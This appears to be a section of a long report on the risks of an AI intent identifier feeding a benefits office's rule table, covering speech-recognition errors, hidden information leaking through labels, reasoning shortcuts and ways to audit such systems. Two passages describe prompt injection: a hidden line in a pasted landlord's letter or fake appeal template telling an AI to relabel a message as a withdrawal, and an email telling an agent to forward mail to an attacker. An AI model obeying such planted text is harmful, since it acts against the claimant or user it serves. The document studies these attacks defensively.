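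Ginjala and colleagues also found a real case of an upgrade that lowered the average error rate but raised it for one group. They tested two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on sentences that volunteers had read aloud. The overall error rate was 12.6% for the medium version and 11.0% for the larger large-v3 version, but for speakers with Indian accents it rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of the larger model's errors on these recordings were words it had inserted. One speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the model transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The incorrect sentence is more plausible than the original, so someone reading only the transcript would have little reason to suspect an error.

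Differences by first language were larger still. With one Whisper model, the error rate of the worst-served group was 15 times that of the best-served group, while the ratio was at most 5.4 with models that use a large language model to produce the transcript. These figures are all for people speaking English, so an office that accepts messages in other languages would need to measure error rates separately for each.

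### Words that nobody spoke

A transcript can also contain whole sentences that the speaker never said. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 recordings of American English through the speech-to-text model Whisper in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others had no speech impairment. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or included false names, relationships or illnesses.

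Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. Long pauses probably explain some of the difference. Recordings from speakers with aphasia were silent or nearly silent for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the others, and recordings with a larger share of silence tended to have more invented text. A caller who puts down the phone to look for a letter also leaves a long silence.

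In one recording, a speaker retold a story in which a girl calls her father to get Fluffy down from a tree. Whisper transcribed this correctly but added a sentence the speaker never said, "That's my daughter." If Whisper added the same sentence to the transcript of a call to the benefits office, the intent identifier could interpret the transcript correctly and still label the call a change of circumstances. The table would then trigger a reassessment of the household because of a daughter the caller never mentioned.

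When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had led to invented text still did. They found no comparable inventions on those recordings with systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and regarded the problem as specific to OpenAI. The problem now extends beyond OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer systems, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, though on a test set they had assembled themselves.

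Whisper still has the problem too. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested it on sounds without speech, and large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). On another set of such sounds, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9%, which fell to 27.3% after adjustments to the model's internal calculations. One would expect far lower rates in ordinary calls, where somebody is speaking most of the time, but these results show that Whisper can produce fluent text when there is nothing to transcribe.

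### From wrong words to wrong labels

A wrong word doesn't always lead to a wrong label. Word error rate counts a dropped "not", which can reverse a request, the same as a dropped "the", which rarely matters. The office therefore can't use that rate to predict how many appeals it will lose.

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) come closer to measuring understanding. They had a speech synthesiser read 120 sentences in 24 voices of different gender, age and accent, and asked models a question about each sentence. Every voice read the same sentences, so wording can't explain why answers differed between voices. In models whose internals they could examine, differences between groups tended to be larger when the model's representations of voice and meaning were more mixed together. They report the same pattern in two closed-source models. However, all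 the voices came from one synthesiser, and real speakers may be easier or harder to understand.

Dialect can also affect how models read written messages. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) gave language models the same questions in standard American English and in African American English, and found systematic differences in accuracy. A language model translated the questions into the dialect, so some of the difference may come from translation errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses recorded interviews, noting that most tests of this kind have relied on synthetic or otherwise restricted text. Neither study tested whether a model recognises what people want from a public office, so the 97% and 88% in the example remain assumptions. An office could replace them with measured rates by having people label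 a sample of the messages it receives.

Repeated misreadings can also change what people do. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African Americans whom voice systems had trouble understanding, and found that the failures made them feel othered. If such users stop contacting the office, it will have no record of the appeals they would have made, and its measured error rate may fall.

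### Requests without a label

A claimant writes on 1 April, 29 days after the decision of 3 March, that she is in hospital and needs three more weeks to prepare her appeal. None of the office's eight labels means "asks for more time". If the model returns "appeal", the table registers an appeal that she hasn't prepared. If it returns "general question", she gets an information page and the deadline passes the next day. Even a perfect reader would have to pick one of the eight labels, so testing the model's accuracy on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

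A model could instead report that no label fits, if the label set includes that option. Chung, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested this ability in *InstructTODS* (2023), using a benchmark that includes requests outside its list of 150 intents. GPT-4 correctly labelled 62.1% of those requests as out of scope, and GPT-3.5 10.9%. Current models probably do much better, but the office's assistant couldn't benefit because it has no label for out-of-scope requests.

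Passing on only one label also discards information the model has. When GPT-4 chose from a list of 77 banking intents, it named the correct one for 74% of messages if allowed one answer, and included it for 86% if allowed three. A rule that received all three candidates could at least handle a message more carefully when "appeal" was one of them.

Adding more labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may choose less accurately from a finer set. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) studied this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A learning algorithm divided the maze into regions, which served as the robot's symbols, and kept subdividing them as it learned. Language models had to translate instructions such as "go east to the end, turn north" into the sequence of regions the robot should cross. The researchers scored each sequence by how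 closely it matched a correct one, with 1 as a perfect match.

With the coarsest division, all four models scored 1, since there was little room for error. With the finest, which had 23 regions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.87 and Claude 3.7 scored 0.34. Scores followed a less regular pattern in a second task, in which the robot had to push a block into a pit and walk across it. They fell at first and then partly recovered, apparently because one intermediate division combined a large region with several small ones beside it, which made the route ambiguous. The way the symbols divided the world therefore mattered as well as their number.

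The study was small, used models from early 2025 and didn't measure whether the robot reached its goal. A learning algorithm produced the study's symbols, whereas people wrote the office's labels and gave them familiar names. But an office that replaced its eight labels with 80 would face the same trade-off. It could distinguish more requests but would probably confuse more of them.

### Unclear messages

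The model has to return a label even when a message is unclear, so its instructions might include the line "If no label clearly fits, return 'general question'." This default has a consequence when a deadline is running, even though it seems cautious because the row for general questions leaves the case as it is.

Suppose that 100 messages in a month are unclear and that 40 of them are appeals. If the default is "general question", the office misses all 40 appeals. If the default is "appeal", it misses none, but 60 requests that weren't appeals also go to the table or a clerk. Either way, the default determines the outcome for all 100 messages, so it is effectively a rule about people's rights, yet it is in the model's instructions rather than in the table that the lawyers approved.

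A default can also create the group difference in the earlier example even if the model reads every clear message correctly. If 3% of group A's appeals and 12% of group B's are unclear, the office still loses 24 appeals from each group. People who are ill, distressed or unfamiliar with official language are probably among the most likely to write unclear messages, and they may depend on their benefits more than other claimants do.

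### Details lost in slots

Even when the model labels the intent correctly, the decision can be wrong if the model fills a slot incorrectly. Suppose a claimant writes on 20 April to appeal against "your letter of 3/4". A British reader would take this as 3 April, 17 days earlier, and an American reader as 4 March, 47 days earlier. If the model chooses 4 March and the claimant's record happens to contain a decision from that day, the agent applies the table and refuses her appeal as late. The refusal letter will correctly count the days from a real decision, and only the claimant will know that she meant a different one.

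Chung and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to confuse slots of the same kind, such as departure and destination or leaving time and arrival time. GPT-4 scored about 86% on individual slots in travel conversations but got the complete set right in only 48% of cases. The office's assistant has fewer slots, so it is more likely to get them all right. Even so, a single wrong slot can be enough to change the decision, so accuracy per slot is a more flattering figure for a supplier to quote than accuracy on the complete set.

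The input to the rules has no field for some details. A claimant who writes "Please withdraw my claim for March only, I had some work that month" wants a small correction. The closest label is "withdrawal of a claim", so the decision table may end all her payments. The words "for March only" would have made an attentive clerk pause, but the rules can't take them into account because they never receive them.

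### Messages written to mislead the model

People who know how the assistant works can word their messages to suit the model. A claimant who begins with "I wish to appeal against your decision of 3 March" will almost certainly get the right label. This is harmless by itself, and advice centres will teach their clients to do it, but it gives a claimant with an adviser a better chance of having their intent recognised than one with the same right to appeal and no adviser.

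Other people may write text designed to get a claimant's message a label she doesn't want. Suppose she pastes her landlord's letter into her message to prove her new rent, and the letter contains a line in tiny print telling any AI system to classify the message as a withdrawal. A language model receives her words and the landlord's as one text and may follow the instruction. A fraudulent website could do the same to many people at once by offering a free appeal template that hides the same instruction.

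The restricted design gives some protection here because an attacker can obtain only decisions that are already reachable for that claimant. A hidden instruction cannot cause a payment into a stranger's account unless a row in the table allows it. But the protection is limited by the worst decision the table allows, and for some claimants the reachable decisions include ending their housing benefit. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%.

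### Statistics based on the labels

The office will probably also count its labels, to plan staffing or to find out whether its decisions satisfy people. Errors in the labels then affect conclusions about whole groups. If p is the true share of messages that are appeals, s the share of appeals that the model recognises, and q the share of other messages that it wrongly labels as appeals, the recorded share is

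recorded share = s × p + q × (1 − p)

Suppose that appeals make up 10% of group A's messages and 10.5% of group B's, and that q is 1% for both. With the recognition rates from the example, the recorded shares are

group A: 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 10.6%

group B: 0.88 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 0.895 = 10.1%

Group B appeals more often, but its recorded appeal rate is lower. A manager could conclude that group B is more content with the decisions it receives and move the budget for appeals advice elsewhere. Collecting more messages would only make the wrong comparison more precise. A new model trained on the old labels may learn the same errors.

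Something similar can happen when researchers use language models to play the people in simulated societies. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews such simulations and argues that biases in individual outputs can grow into distortions of the whole, such as a consensus that exists only in the simulation. The office's labels don't influence one another as simulated people do, so its errors add up without compounding, but that was enough to reverse the comparison in the example.

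### Trust in a readable last step

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. A readable decision step could encourage it. A clerk who reviews a refused appeal can look up the row, count the days and find everything in order. He may then feel that he has checked the whole decision, although he has checked only the part least likely to be wrong. The claimant may be even less inclined to object, because the letter cites a published rule and its arithmetic is correct.

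Taillandier and colleagues call the equivalent risk in simulations "physics washing". A simulation may represent roads, distances and timetables rigorously while an unvalidated language model decides how people behave, and the rigour of the first part makes the second seem more credible. They recommend combining language models with explicit rules, but consider this insufficient unless researchers also test the behaviour itself. Their paper is a review and includes no experiment on how much people's trust changes. The risk in the benefits office is plausible by analogy, but its size is unknown.

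Readability could also have the opposite effect. If the refusal letter begins "You appealed on 20 April against our decision of 4 March", the claimant can see at once that the office has misidentified the decision she appealed. An end-to-end neural network might give her nothing so specific to dispute. The effect probably depends largely on whether the person reading the explanation also knows what the message meant, as the claimant does. To test this, researchers could give officials the same wrongly labelled cases with and without the rule, and with and without the original message, and count how many errors they catch.

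### Human clerks misread too

Defenders of the assistant can reply that human clerks also misread messages, because they get tired, don't know some dialects, or in some cases are prejudiced. An office that rejects a model with a 4.8% loss rate in favour of clerks with a 6% loss rate makes matters worse. The speech recognition studies can't be used to compare models with clerks, because they treat human transcripts as correct and so count every disagreement as the machine's error.

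Clerks make mistakes too, but one model's errors have different consequences from those of many clerks, even at the same average rate. Suppose an office has 40 clerks, each of whom misses 5% of appeals, independently of the others. A claimant who hears nothing and writes again will probably reach a different clerk, and the chance that both miss her appeal is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If a model misses 5% of appeals because it doesn't recognise certain phrases, a claimant who uses one in her first message may well use it again in her second, and the model will miss both. Running the model several times would catch errors that vary between runs, but not these. If many offices use the same model, moving to another town won't help her either.

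A clerk can also read the message and the case record together, notice that someone who received a decision two weeks ago is unlikely to be asking a general question, and call to check. The assistant's model receives only the message, and its table uses only the label and the record. Designers could give the model the record too, but the record would then influence the decision in a way that nobody can read.

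The office can test the model on 10,000 old messages overnight, measure its loss rate for each group and correct a fault everywhere at once. Nobody could do this with 40 clerks, whose errors may go unmeasured for years. But these advantages only matter if the office runs the tests, and it has less reason to if it believes its lawyers have already checked the decisions.

The comparison with clerks bears on whether to use the model, but it doesn't support the premise about the interface, because approving the rule table wouldn't guarantee lawful decisions with human readers either. To choose between clerks and the model, the office could give both the same 1,000 appeals and compare the losses in each group. If the clerks lost 15% of group B's appeals, a model that lost 12% would be an improvement for group B, even though its members would still be four times as likely as group A's to lose an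 appeal.

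## Labels that carry hidden information

A misread message puts a wrong label into the rule table, but even a correct label can carry information into the decision step beyond what the label's name describes. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which divide the work in the same way as the benefits office's assistant.

### Concept bottleneck models

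In a concept bottleneck model, an opaque network takes an input such as an X-ray and predicts a list of named concepts, for example whether the knee has a bone spur. A second model, usually much simpler, predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. If f is the part that reads and g the part that decides, as in the office's pipeline, then

concepts = f(input)

answer = g(f(input))

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built models of this kind to grade knee arthritis from ten concepts that radiologists use and to identify 200 bird species from 112 features such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an image flaw for a bone spur, she can correct that concept, and g recalculates the grade.

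They compared three ways of training. In independent training, f learns from people's concept labels and g learns to predict the answer from the same true labels, so neither part adapts to the other. In sequential training, f learns first and g then learns from f's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where a small λ lets the model distort its concepts if this improves the answer. On the birds, joint training had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. On the knees, all the models were about equally accurate.

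Joint training therefore seemed to offer most of an opaque model's accuracy along with readable concepts. In 2021, two groups of researchers showed that the concepts in jointly trained models can contain much more information than their names suggest.

### Two facts in one number

Most of these models pass on soft labels, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, rather than hard labels, which are yes or no. A probability can encode a second fact in addition to the yes-or-no answer.

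Suppose the office gives up its written table and trains f and g jointly on past cases, in which officials asked people who wrote in a second language for extra proof of identity, although no rule required this. Take a type of message that is an appeal 62.5% of the time, whoever writes it. An accurate f would always return 0.625, but the trained f returns 0.64 for native speakers and 0.61 for everyone else, and g learns to require extra proof whenever the number is below 0.625. The rule therefore sorts people by their first language, which isn't one of the concepts, but to anyone who reads g it looks like a sensible rule that doubtful appeals need more evidence.

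Joint training favours this code because it barely increases the error in the concept. Returning 0.61 or 0.64 instead of 0.625 adds only about 0.0007 bits to the average concept error, by the usual measure. If half the writers use a second language and officials always followed their habit, the code removes one bit of error from the answer. λ would have to exceed about 1,400 before the code stopped reducing the total training error. Koh and colleagues used values of 1 and 0.01.

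Hard labels remove the code, because 0.61 and 0.64 both become "appeal". Setting the probability to 1 after a clerk confirms that a message is an appeal also removes it. The second-language writer then no longer has to send extra proof, so the clerk's confirmation changes the decision even though the label was never in doubt.

Several probabilities can together encode hidden information. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a network that rates "fur" slightly above "tail" when it recognises a cat and the other way round for a dog. Both animals have fur and a tail, but g can tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities.

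### What the experiments found

If a predicted concept carried only its stated meaning, a model using it shouldn't do much better than one given the concept's true value. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the knee X-rays with models that had only one concept each. Predictions from the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single predicted value evidently carried information about the whole knee. Independently trained models did about as well as predictions from the true concept, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method that achieves the goals of concept bottleneck models.

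*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that training f separately doesn't prevent leakage if g then learns from f's probabilities. The experiment used images of handwritten digits with all the fours and fives removed. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so the true answer to both was always no. g had to predict whether each digit was odd or even from f's two probabilities. Because the true answers gave no information about this, g should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probability that an image is a four depends on how much it resembles a four, and g had learned to use such resemblances to predict whether other digits were odd or even.

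*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test with artificial data. The concepts were unrelated to the answer, yet soft labels produced high accuracy. Hard labels reduced accuracy to about 0.5, as expected for unrelated concepts.

Hard labels can also leak information if there are enough of them, because a long list of yes-or-no answers describes an image fairly well, whatever the questions. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images and recording which side each image fell on. Using hard labels, g classified digits as odd or even with 56% accuracy from one concept and 78% from 100. Soft labels for the same concepts gave 59% and 92%.

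Another experiment left out a concept that the model needed. The answer depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the model has to guess, so knowing only those two facts allows at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% because they had encoded the third fact in the probabilities for the other two. A person reading those probabilities would not have known it was there.

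Havasi and colleagues measured how leakage affects the concepts themselves. Besides the birds, they used hospital records, from which the models predicted a score used to warn staff when a patient is getting worse. In the table, "concepts" is the share of cases in which the model got every concept right, and "answer" is the share in which it got the species or the score right.

| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: answer |
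|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft labels, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard labels | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard labels, each concept predicted in light of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The second row is the most striking, because the model identified 82% of the birds but almost never got all 112 concepts right for any one bird. With the same λ, Koh and colleagues had reported an average error of only 3.1% per concept. Both results can be true, since a small error rate on each concept leaves few birds with a perfect description, but the average made the concepts look much more trustworthy than they were.

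Havasi and colleagues then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. The models with hard labels improved, but the jointly trained models with soft labels still gave wrong answers even with every concept correct, because the corrections had erased the code that g relied on.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts give about the answer beyond what the true concepts give:

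leakage = H(answer | true concepts) − H(answer | true and predicted concepts)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example of the second-language writers, knowing that a message is an appeal leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the office will ask for extra proof. Also knowing f's number removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

Estimating the two terms requires training two classifiers, one with the predicted concepts and one without, and comparing their errors. Makonnen and colleagues tried this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the leakage fell. However, they varied with the type of classifier, and a few were negative, even though the real quantity cannot be. The measure also requires the true concepts, so the office would need people to label a sample of messages.

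Havasi and colleagues instead measure a possible cause of leakage. Their completeness score is the share of the input's relevant information that the concepts capture. A low score means that f could improve the answer by passing along information the concepts miss. But leakage can occur even with a perfect score. The concepts in the table above were complete, and the soft labels still leaked, partly because f predicted each concept separately and couldn't represent that some of them never occur together.

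### A dispute about harmless leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage, which most researchers have treated as a defect, is necessary because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 48% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed outputs identified 73%. The second model predicted the named concepts about as well as the first, and its answers improved when people corrected its concept predictions.

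The second model needed special training for this, with a penalty for errors in the answer after all the concepts had been corrected. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five outputs to which g gave the most weight. The two models' lists shared 4.3 outputs on average, almost as many as the lists of two independently trained models. Without the special training, they shared 2.0.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly. But the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy come from outputs that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong for a model with hard labels and a readable g, since a person can work out each of its answers from the labels, even when the answer is bad. For identifying birds, most people would choose the more accurate model,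 but an office that has to give reasons for refusing an appeal could not cite an unnamed output.

An October 2026 reply by Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, questions whether such leakage is harmless even by Espinosa Zarlenga's standard. It proves that correcting a concept can make the answer worse by any amount, even when a model meets one of the standard's two conditions exactly and the other as closely as one likes.

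Correcting a wrong label can cause an error. Suppose f passes g a label and an unnamed flag, and g has learned to treat the label as wrong when the flag is set. An appeal arrives, f returns "not an appeal" with the flag set, and g correctly registers the appeal. A clerk then notices the wrong label and changes it to "appeal". The flag is still set, so g treats the corrected label as wrong and does not register the appeal.

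Verghese and colleagues add that people rarely check every concept. A model trained to give good answers when every concept is corrected can still give worse answers when only some are, especially if its list of concepts is incomplete. They also propose penalising any single correction that raises the error, and report that the two penalties together greatly reduce how often partial corrections do harm, and how much, without reducing accuracy.

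### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Leakage gives a label an extra meaning besides its stated one. Researchers have found that a label in a neuro-symbolic system can also have an entirely different meaning from the stated one, even when the system's final answers are right. In these systems, a neural network identifies symbols and written logic draws conclusions from them.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car system with the rule that the car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Some systems of this type assign zero probability to any output that breaks the rule. But as Wentworth argued about logical models in general, nothing in the rule connects the variable "green" with the colour of the light.

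Training on final answers may not teach a network the intended concepts, though designers often hope it will. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that a network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still give the right answer on every training example, because a car has to stop for both. The paper calls this a "reasoning shortcut", following earlier work by Marconato and colleagues. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the rules would let it drive on with a pedestrian in the road.

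Addition gives an example that one can check completely. Suppose a network reads images of the digits 1, 2 and 3, and ordinary arithmetic adds them. The training data contain only 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 3 = 6. The network learns to read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1.

| Images | Correct sum | What the network reads | Sum it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | 3 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 (training) | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
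| 1 and 3 (new) | 4 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 1 and 1 (new) | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

Its training accuracy is 100%, although it misreads two of the three digits every time. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) analyses a similar swap and traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, here the fact that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a general definition. In simplified form, a shortcut is a way α of renaming the symbols such that

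g(α(c)) = g(c) for every training case c, but α(c) ≠ c for at least one

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the swap gives the right sum for every pair of 1 and 2. A single example of 1 + 1 = 2 would expose the swap.

### When this can happen to an intent identifier

The office could produce a shortcut of its own if it trained the intent identifier on 20,000 past messages and the action officials took on each, without having anyone label the messages. Suppose both appeals and complaints went to a reviewing officer at the time. The model could then swap the two labels and still match every past action, and lawyers who checked the rule table would find nothing wrong. If the office later set up a complaints team and changed the table's row for complaints, every appeal would go to that team because the model labels appeals as complaints.

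A general-purpose language model already associates the word "appeal" with its ordinary meaning, so a complete swap is unlikely, but a gradual shift is easier to imagine. If the supplier keeps retraining the model on which cases ended without a dispute, the model may start to label appeals from people who seldom protest as "general question". This would in effect be joint training. The experiments on leakage used images, hospital records or artificial data, so they can't show how large the effect would be in an intent identifier.

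Confidence scores can carry hidden information if the decision step learns from them, as in the example of 0.61 and 0.64. A threshold that lawyers choose in advance is safer because it can't adapt to a code. Such a threshold can still treat groups differently, since the model may be less confident about messages in a dialect even when it labels them correctly.

Free-text slots leave the most room for hidden information. Suppose the model fills a slot called "reason for the appeal" with "claimant explains that her rent is wrong" for one person and "claimant alleges that her rent is wrong" for another. A rule table that only copies this text into the file is unaffected. But a clerk or a second language model that reads the wording may trust the second claimant less, and no row of the table would show why.

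Hidden information in the label can't bias the decision, except through any free text, as long as the office's assistant keeps its current design, in which a separately trained model passes one hard label to a table that people wrote. The model isn't rewarded for inventing a code, and the table can't learn one. The row for appeals only checks a date. The label can still be wrong or correlate with other facts about the writer, as hard labels did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment. A written row can't exploit such a correlation, but a statistical model trained on the stored labels could.

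The office can undo this separation by hand. If staff notice that many messages labelled "general question" are really appeals, they may add a row that sends some of these messages to a clerk. That helps claimants, but the table now depends on which messages this particular model labels "general question", much as g adapts to f in sequential training. When the supplier replaces the model, the row may no longer fit the new model's labels.

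### Remedies and what they cost

In experiments by Havasi and colleagues, models with hard labels were less accurate than those with the best soft labels, by 3.2 percentage points on the birds and 1.4 on the hospital records. Predicting each concept in light of the earlier ones recovered most of the loss on the birds and all of it on the hospital records, but training took about five times as long on the birds and seven times as long on the records. The accuracy difference on the birds may not come from the labels alone, because the hard-label models used a small neural network as g, while the others used a simple linear formula. The neural network made the hard-label models' decision step harder to read, although their labels were more reliable.

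In Koh and colleagues' experiment, independent training lowered accuracy by about four points on the bird task and made almost no difference on the knee task. Accuracy falls much further when important concepts are missing, as it did with the 22 bird concepts. Developers can add the missing concepts, but people then have to identify and label them. Havasi and colleagues instead put the missing information into a separate channel. Users can switch it off when they need an answer that the named concepts fully explain, but this lowers accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training the model so that each internal label can be predicted from its corresponding concept alone, which leaves less room for the label to carry other information.

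Reasoning shortcuts need a different remedy, since a hard label can be swapped as easily as a soft one. Designers can choose training cases that break the symmetry, such as 1 + 1, or have people label some of the symbols directly. The benefits office would need about 200 hand-labelled messages to discover that "appeal" and "complaint" had been swapped, and many more to detect a gradual shift. Labelling them takes staff time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

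The office has an advantage over the bird researchers because its written table guarantees that the concepts are complete. A leaky model could gain accuracy only by imitating habits of past officials that are not in the table.

A hard label omits the model's uncertainty, but the office could keep a little of it by adding a ninth label, "unclear". The lawyers would set the threshold for that label, and a new row would send the message to a clerk.

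## Finding the components that affect decisions

So far the benefits office's assistant has had one opaque component. A working version would probably have several, such as a spam filter, a speech recogniser for phone calls, a program that reads scanned letters, and a language model that rewrites standard letters in plainer words. The office needs to know which of them can affect its decisions, and how badly. It can find out in five steps.

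| Step | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace where each output goes | Every component that could affect a decision | How large the effect is |
| Replace the output and rerun the rules | Every decision the component could cause | How often it causes them |
| Weight real errors by harm | The mistakes that do the most damage on average | Damage to small groups, and mistakes absent from the sample |
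| Compare groups and reworded messages | Errors that fall unevenly | Differences nobody thought of testing |
| Analyse hazards across the whole system | Accidents in which every part works as designed | Whatever the analysts don't imagine, and all frequencies |

The first two steps don't depend on how accurate the models are, so the office can complete them before anyone starts checking labels.

### Tracing where outputs go

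The office starts by listing every opaque component and where its output goes. Besides the rule table, outputs go into logs that managers use for statistics, files that clerks read, and sometimes the data on which the supplier trains its next model. The list should also include the defaults that replace missing outputs. If the software fills in "general question" when the language model takes more than ten seconds, a slow connection can deprive somebody of her appeal.

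Software can do part of this work through data-flow tracking, also known as taint tracking. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects the use of this technique in AI agents to Denning's 1976 work on computer security. The program tags each piece of data with its source, and anything it calculates from several pieces gets all their tags. Before an important action, the program checks the tags on the data used to choose that action.

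*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, an agent that Microsoft researchers built on this principle. In one example, a malicious email contains instructions to forward the top message in the user's mailbox to an attacker. Because the email came from outside, FIDES treats anything the model produces with the email in its context as untrusted, and it may not send mail to an external address based on that output. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack of this kind in the AgentDojo tests.

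Tracking through a language model is crude, however. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that nobody can yet tell which of the model's inputs affected its output, so a tracker has to assume that all of them did. After a few steps, everything carries every tag, which makes the tags useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests tags that estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

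A simple tracker could also miss the most important path in the office's assistant. Many trackers follow only values that a program copies or calculates with. The language model's label selects a row of the table, but the lawyers had already written the decision in that row, so such a tracker would not tag the words "refuse to register the appeal". The office needs either a person to read the table or a tracker that also tags anything that depends on which row is selected.

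The tracing should show that the intent identifier can affect every decision, and so can the spam filter, because a message it removes never reaches the table. The model that rewords letters doesn't affect any decisions, though it can affect what a claimant does next.

### Trying every label on every record

A readable decision step takes little compute, so the office can test which labels matter instead of guessing. It can run the rule table on 10,000 stored case records with each of the eight labels, for a total of 80,000 evaluations, which take 80 seconds at 1,000 per second. This gives the exact set of reachable decisions for each record without running the language model, provided that the model can pass on only the labels. The replay also finds any combination of label and record for which the table has no row.

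Slots increase the number of evaluations. Trying each label with each of 365 dates takes 29.2 million evaluations, or about eight hours. But the table only compares the date with the dates of the office's past decisions, so each record needs only those dates and one that matches none of them. For a claimant with two past decisions, trying eight labels with three dates takes 24 evaluations.

The office can then sort the records by the worst decision that any label could cause. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 people are not receiving a benefit and have had no recent decision. No label can end their payments or make them miss an appeal deadline, although a misread new claim could still cost them a few weeks' money. The office should give most of its attention to the other 4,000.

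One message can also change the record used to process the next one. For a claimant who sends five messages, there are 8⁵, or 32,768, possible sequences of labels. A computer can try them all for one record, but for 10,000 records it would have to try 328 million. Next year's claimants may also have combinations of benefits that appear in no stored record, but staff can invent records with new combinations and add them to the replay.

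A free-text slot allows too many texts to replay them all, but tracing how the text is used can reduce the number needed. If the table only copies the text into the file, one text can represent all of them. If a rule checks whether the text contains the word "hospital", two texts are enough, one with the word and one without. But if a clerk or a second language model reads the text before deciding something, any change of wording could matter, and the office can only replay a sample.

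The office could, for instance, take 600 texts that the model wrote, reword each without changing its meaning, and check whether the second model's decision changes. If none of the 600 decisions changes, the office can be 95% confident that rewording would change fewer than 0.5% of such decisions, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 5%. This estimate applies only to texts and rewordings like those in the sample. An attacker looks for the rare text that changes the decision, and random sampling will probably miss it.

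When the later steps are opaque too, testers have to rerun the whole system for every replacement. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) with a program that captions photographs. One component lists the things in the picture, a second writes 500 possible captions from the list, and a third picks the best. Paid online workers corrected each component's output in turn, and the researchers fed the corrections back into the program.

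| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of things in the picture | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of the best caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

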